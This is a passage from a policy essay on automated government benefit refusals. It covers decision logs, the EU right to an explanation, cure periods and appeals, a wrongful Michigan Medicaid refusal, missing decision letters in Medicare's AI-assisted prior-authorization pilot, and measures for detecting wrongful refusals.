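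| If income is 1,500 or more | refuse | Calculated by the rules engine |
| Action | procedural refusal | Deadline passed on 14 May |

Anyone reviewing the case can apply version 7 of the rules to these facts and see whether the result follows. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a government system be able to reproduce a decision when somebody challenges it, which requires records of the data, the software version and any model's parameters. A language model makes this harder because it can give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may withdraw the version the agency used. If the model only extracts facts, the log can hold the passage it relied on for each one, and the reviewer can check the fact against the passage without running the model again.

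A log can still be wrong. If a clerk filed the payslip under another person's name, the log will show that no payslip arrived. A log can also omit facts that nobody thought to code. Landau and colleagues therefore argue that people appealing a decision must be able to raise anything relevant to the legal standard, including factors the automated process never considered.

Once the log exists, a language model can safely help write the refusal letter if code inserts the name of the missing item, the dates and the deadline, as it does in a request for information.

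### The EU right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit too poor. She asked how the assessment worked. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling in the case, says that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how.

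The judges suggested telling the person affected how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. If an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the company must show the material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the right to an explanation.

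The case concerned a private credit score, but the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also covers public authorities. An agency that fully automates benefit refusals should therefore expect a similar duty. A plausible letter from a language model would not meet that duty unless the agency could show that the letter accurately described what its system had done.

A rules engine can calculate the kind of comparison the judges suggested. The city could tell the applicant that she would qualify with proof of income below 1,500. But it has to choose its comparisons carefully. Telling someone who earns 1,900 and has no child that she would qualify if she were 67 and earned 1,400 is accurate but of little use. It would help her more to see the recorded facts that counted against her, so that she can correct any that are wrong.

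### Curing a refusal without starting again

A cure period lets an applicant who has been refused supply what was missing and have the agency reopen the original application. US food assistance rules provide one for applicants who caused the delay in processing their application. If the state refuses them, its notice must explain what they still have to do, and they have 30 days from the date of the notice to do it without filing a new application. They normally lose benefits for the month in which they applied.

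Reopening the original application also keeps its date, which can save the applicant from losing months of payments. Applicants have little to gain from ignoring deadlines, even if they can reopen an application later, because they receive nothing in the meantime. A better reason to limit the period for reopening is that evidence goes out of date. A March payslip submitted in December doesn't show what the applicant earned over the summer, so the agency would need to ask about all the months in between. Ninety days seems a reasonable compromise for income that changes slowly.

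### Payment while an appeal is pending

A cure period helps when the document exists and the only problem is that it is missing from the application. If the applicant thinks the agency is wrong, she has to appeal, and somebody must bear the loss while she waits. If people already enrolled in Medicaid ask for a hearing before their coverage ends, the state must generally continue it until the hearing decision, though it may reclaim the cost if they lose. This protection doesn't help new applicants, who have no coverage to continue.

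The possible debt may deter people from appealing even when they would have won. The rent supplement notice should therefore state the amount at risk, such as 600 for a three-month appeal, and let people appeal without taking the payments. The city could pay new applicants during an appeal if the evidence already in the file makes eligibility likely, and give priority to appeals from new applicants it doesn't pay.

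### A wrongful Medicaid refusal in Michigan

Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare inflammatory disease, takes eight medicines a day. She applied for Medicaid in Michigan in August 2025, after losing private insurance. The state refused her in September, and she did not win coverage until January 2026. While she waited, she paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines and saw her doctor less often to avoid the bills.

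KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, published in July 2026, reports that Noon qualified under a programme for disabled people who work. Medicaid should count only half of some disabled people's earnings. The refusal gave incorrect income information and stated that Noon was not disabled. Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, believes that the state's computer system failed to identify her as disabled although the state already had all the information it needed. If Kolosova is right, the system's record was incomplete, and asking Noon for more paperwork would not have corrected it.

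Her notice was also more specific than Perdue's. But a clear reason is of limited use if nobody who answers the telephone can act on an applicant's reply. She could see that the state had her disability wrong, but the error took four months to correct. When she telephoned, staff did not know about the programme she had applied for.

The extent of the problem is disputed. Michigan is not aware of widespread faults, and Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system, found none that caused routine refusals of disabled people. Kolosova's organisation hears of two or three refusals a month under the same programme, which could mean refusals are rare or few people find a lawyer. Advocates also warned in 2024 that the system was moving disabled people onto a plan that covered only family planning and sexual health. Since January 2025 the software has had to check every other kind of coverage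 before approving that plan. The state denies that it made the change to correct errors.

### Medicare decisions without letters

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has had a more basic problem with notices. Since January 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures under a pilot called WISeR. Private companies review the requests, and the government invited them to use AI. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes letters that the federal agency CMS sent the companies in the first three months:

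- In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The company was supposed to decide within three.
- In Arizona, CMS had learned that the company had sent no decision letters to patients or providers.
- In Washington, providers' complaints concerned blank or incomplete letters.

These records concern decisions that never reached patients, and they don't show how the companies handle requests with missing medical evidence. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed a rushed start. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) uses an earlier set of records to report delays, refusals and accounts of patient harm. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

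The way the government pays the companies makes the missing letters more worrying. A company can earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, and it loses its payment for that case if the patient wins an appeal. A patient with a blank letter has little to base an appeal on. The letters contain no evidence that any company withheld reasons deliberately, but the government should not pay a company for a refusal until the patient has received a complete explanation.

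### Why few people appeal

Perdue did not appeal, and Noon told reporters that she had often wanted to give up. Landau and colleagues list the usual obstacles: confusing procedures, more paperwork, time away from work or care, and too few free lawyers. Reapplying can also be quicker than appealing, even for someone who would win the appeal. People who think the computer must be right, or who fear annoying the agency, may neither appeal nor reapply.

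Other corrections happen outside the appeal process, so appeal statistics don't include them. Lawyers in Florida told KFF Health News that they often restore Medicaid for eligible people by contacting the state agency's general counsel directly, a route most people do not know about. In Texas, system errors removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid, according to a 2024 federal report.

Many decisions can therefore be wrong even when the appeal rate is low. In a hypothetical example, two cities each refuse 1,000 people, and every appeal reaches the right result.

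| | City with clear notices | City with vague notices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 400 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 40 | 20 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 45 | 6 |
| Appeal rate | 8.5% | 2.6% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 47% | 77% |

The second city makes four times as many mistakes and gets fewer than a third as many appeals. The high success rate of those appeals is a warning, but it comes from only 26 cases, and people who appeal may differ from those who don't. In a real case, Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

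Landau and colleagues suggest that a high rate of challenges may indicate a flawed system. It may also mean that the agency has started writing better notices. If the new tax law works, more people may object to automatic corrections at first, and the IRS should not count that as a failure.

### Measures that reveal a badly set system

An agency can learn more by following what happens to cases with missing information.

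| Measure | What a high figure suggests | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refusals that are procedural | People can't answer the requests, or never get them | Ineligible people stop replying |
| Repeat requests for the same item | The agency loses documents or asks unclearly | Applicants send unreadable copies |
| Procedural refusals reversed once documents arrive | The deadline is too short | A generous cure period makes reversals easier |
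| Errors in a random sample of decided cases | The rules, the data or the staff are at fault | The reviewers apply the rules differently |

The first of these is the easiest to collect. KCUR (2023), a public radio station, reported that three-quarters of the people who lost Medicaid in Missouri in June and July 2023 lost it for procedural reasons. That figure doesn't show how many of them were eligible. An agency could also improve its figure just by leaving cases undecided, so it should publish the number of pending cases as well.

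Reversals help estimate how many refused applicants were eligible. Suppose the city issues 400 procedural refusals, 160 of those people later send the missing document, and 136 of them turn out to qualify. Then at least 34% of the 400 were eligible. The true share may be much higher, because nobody knows whether the other 240 qualified.

Only a random sample covers them. If each of the two cities above reviewed 200 refusals, the first would expect to find about 10% wrong, give or take 4 percentage points, and the second about 40%, give or take 7, so the two would be easy to tell apart. The sample should also include approvals and, as with the automated veterans' claims, cases that software decided alone.

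Reviewers have to do more than reread the file. Suppose 300 of the second city's 400 wrongful refusals went to eligible people whose payslips were missing. A reviewer with only the file would mark each of these refusals as correct, and the measured error rate would fall to 10%, the same as in the first city. To find these 300 errors, reviewers have to telephone the applicants, search the wage records, and get the payslips.
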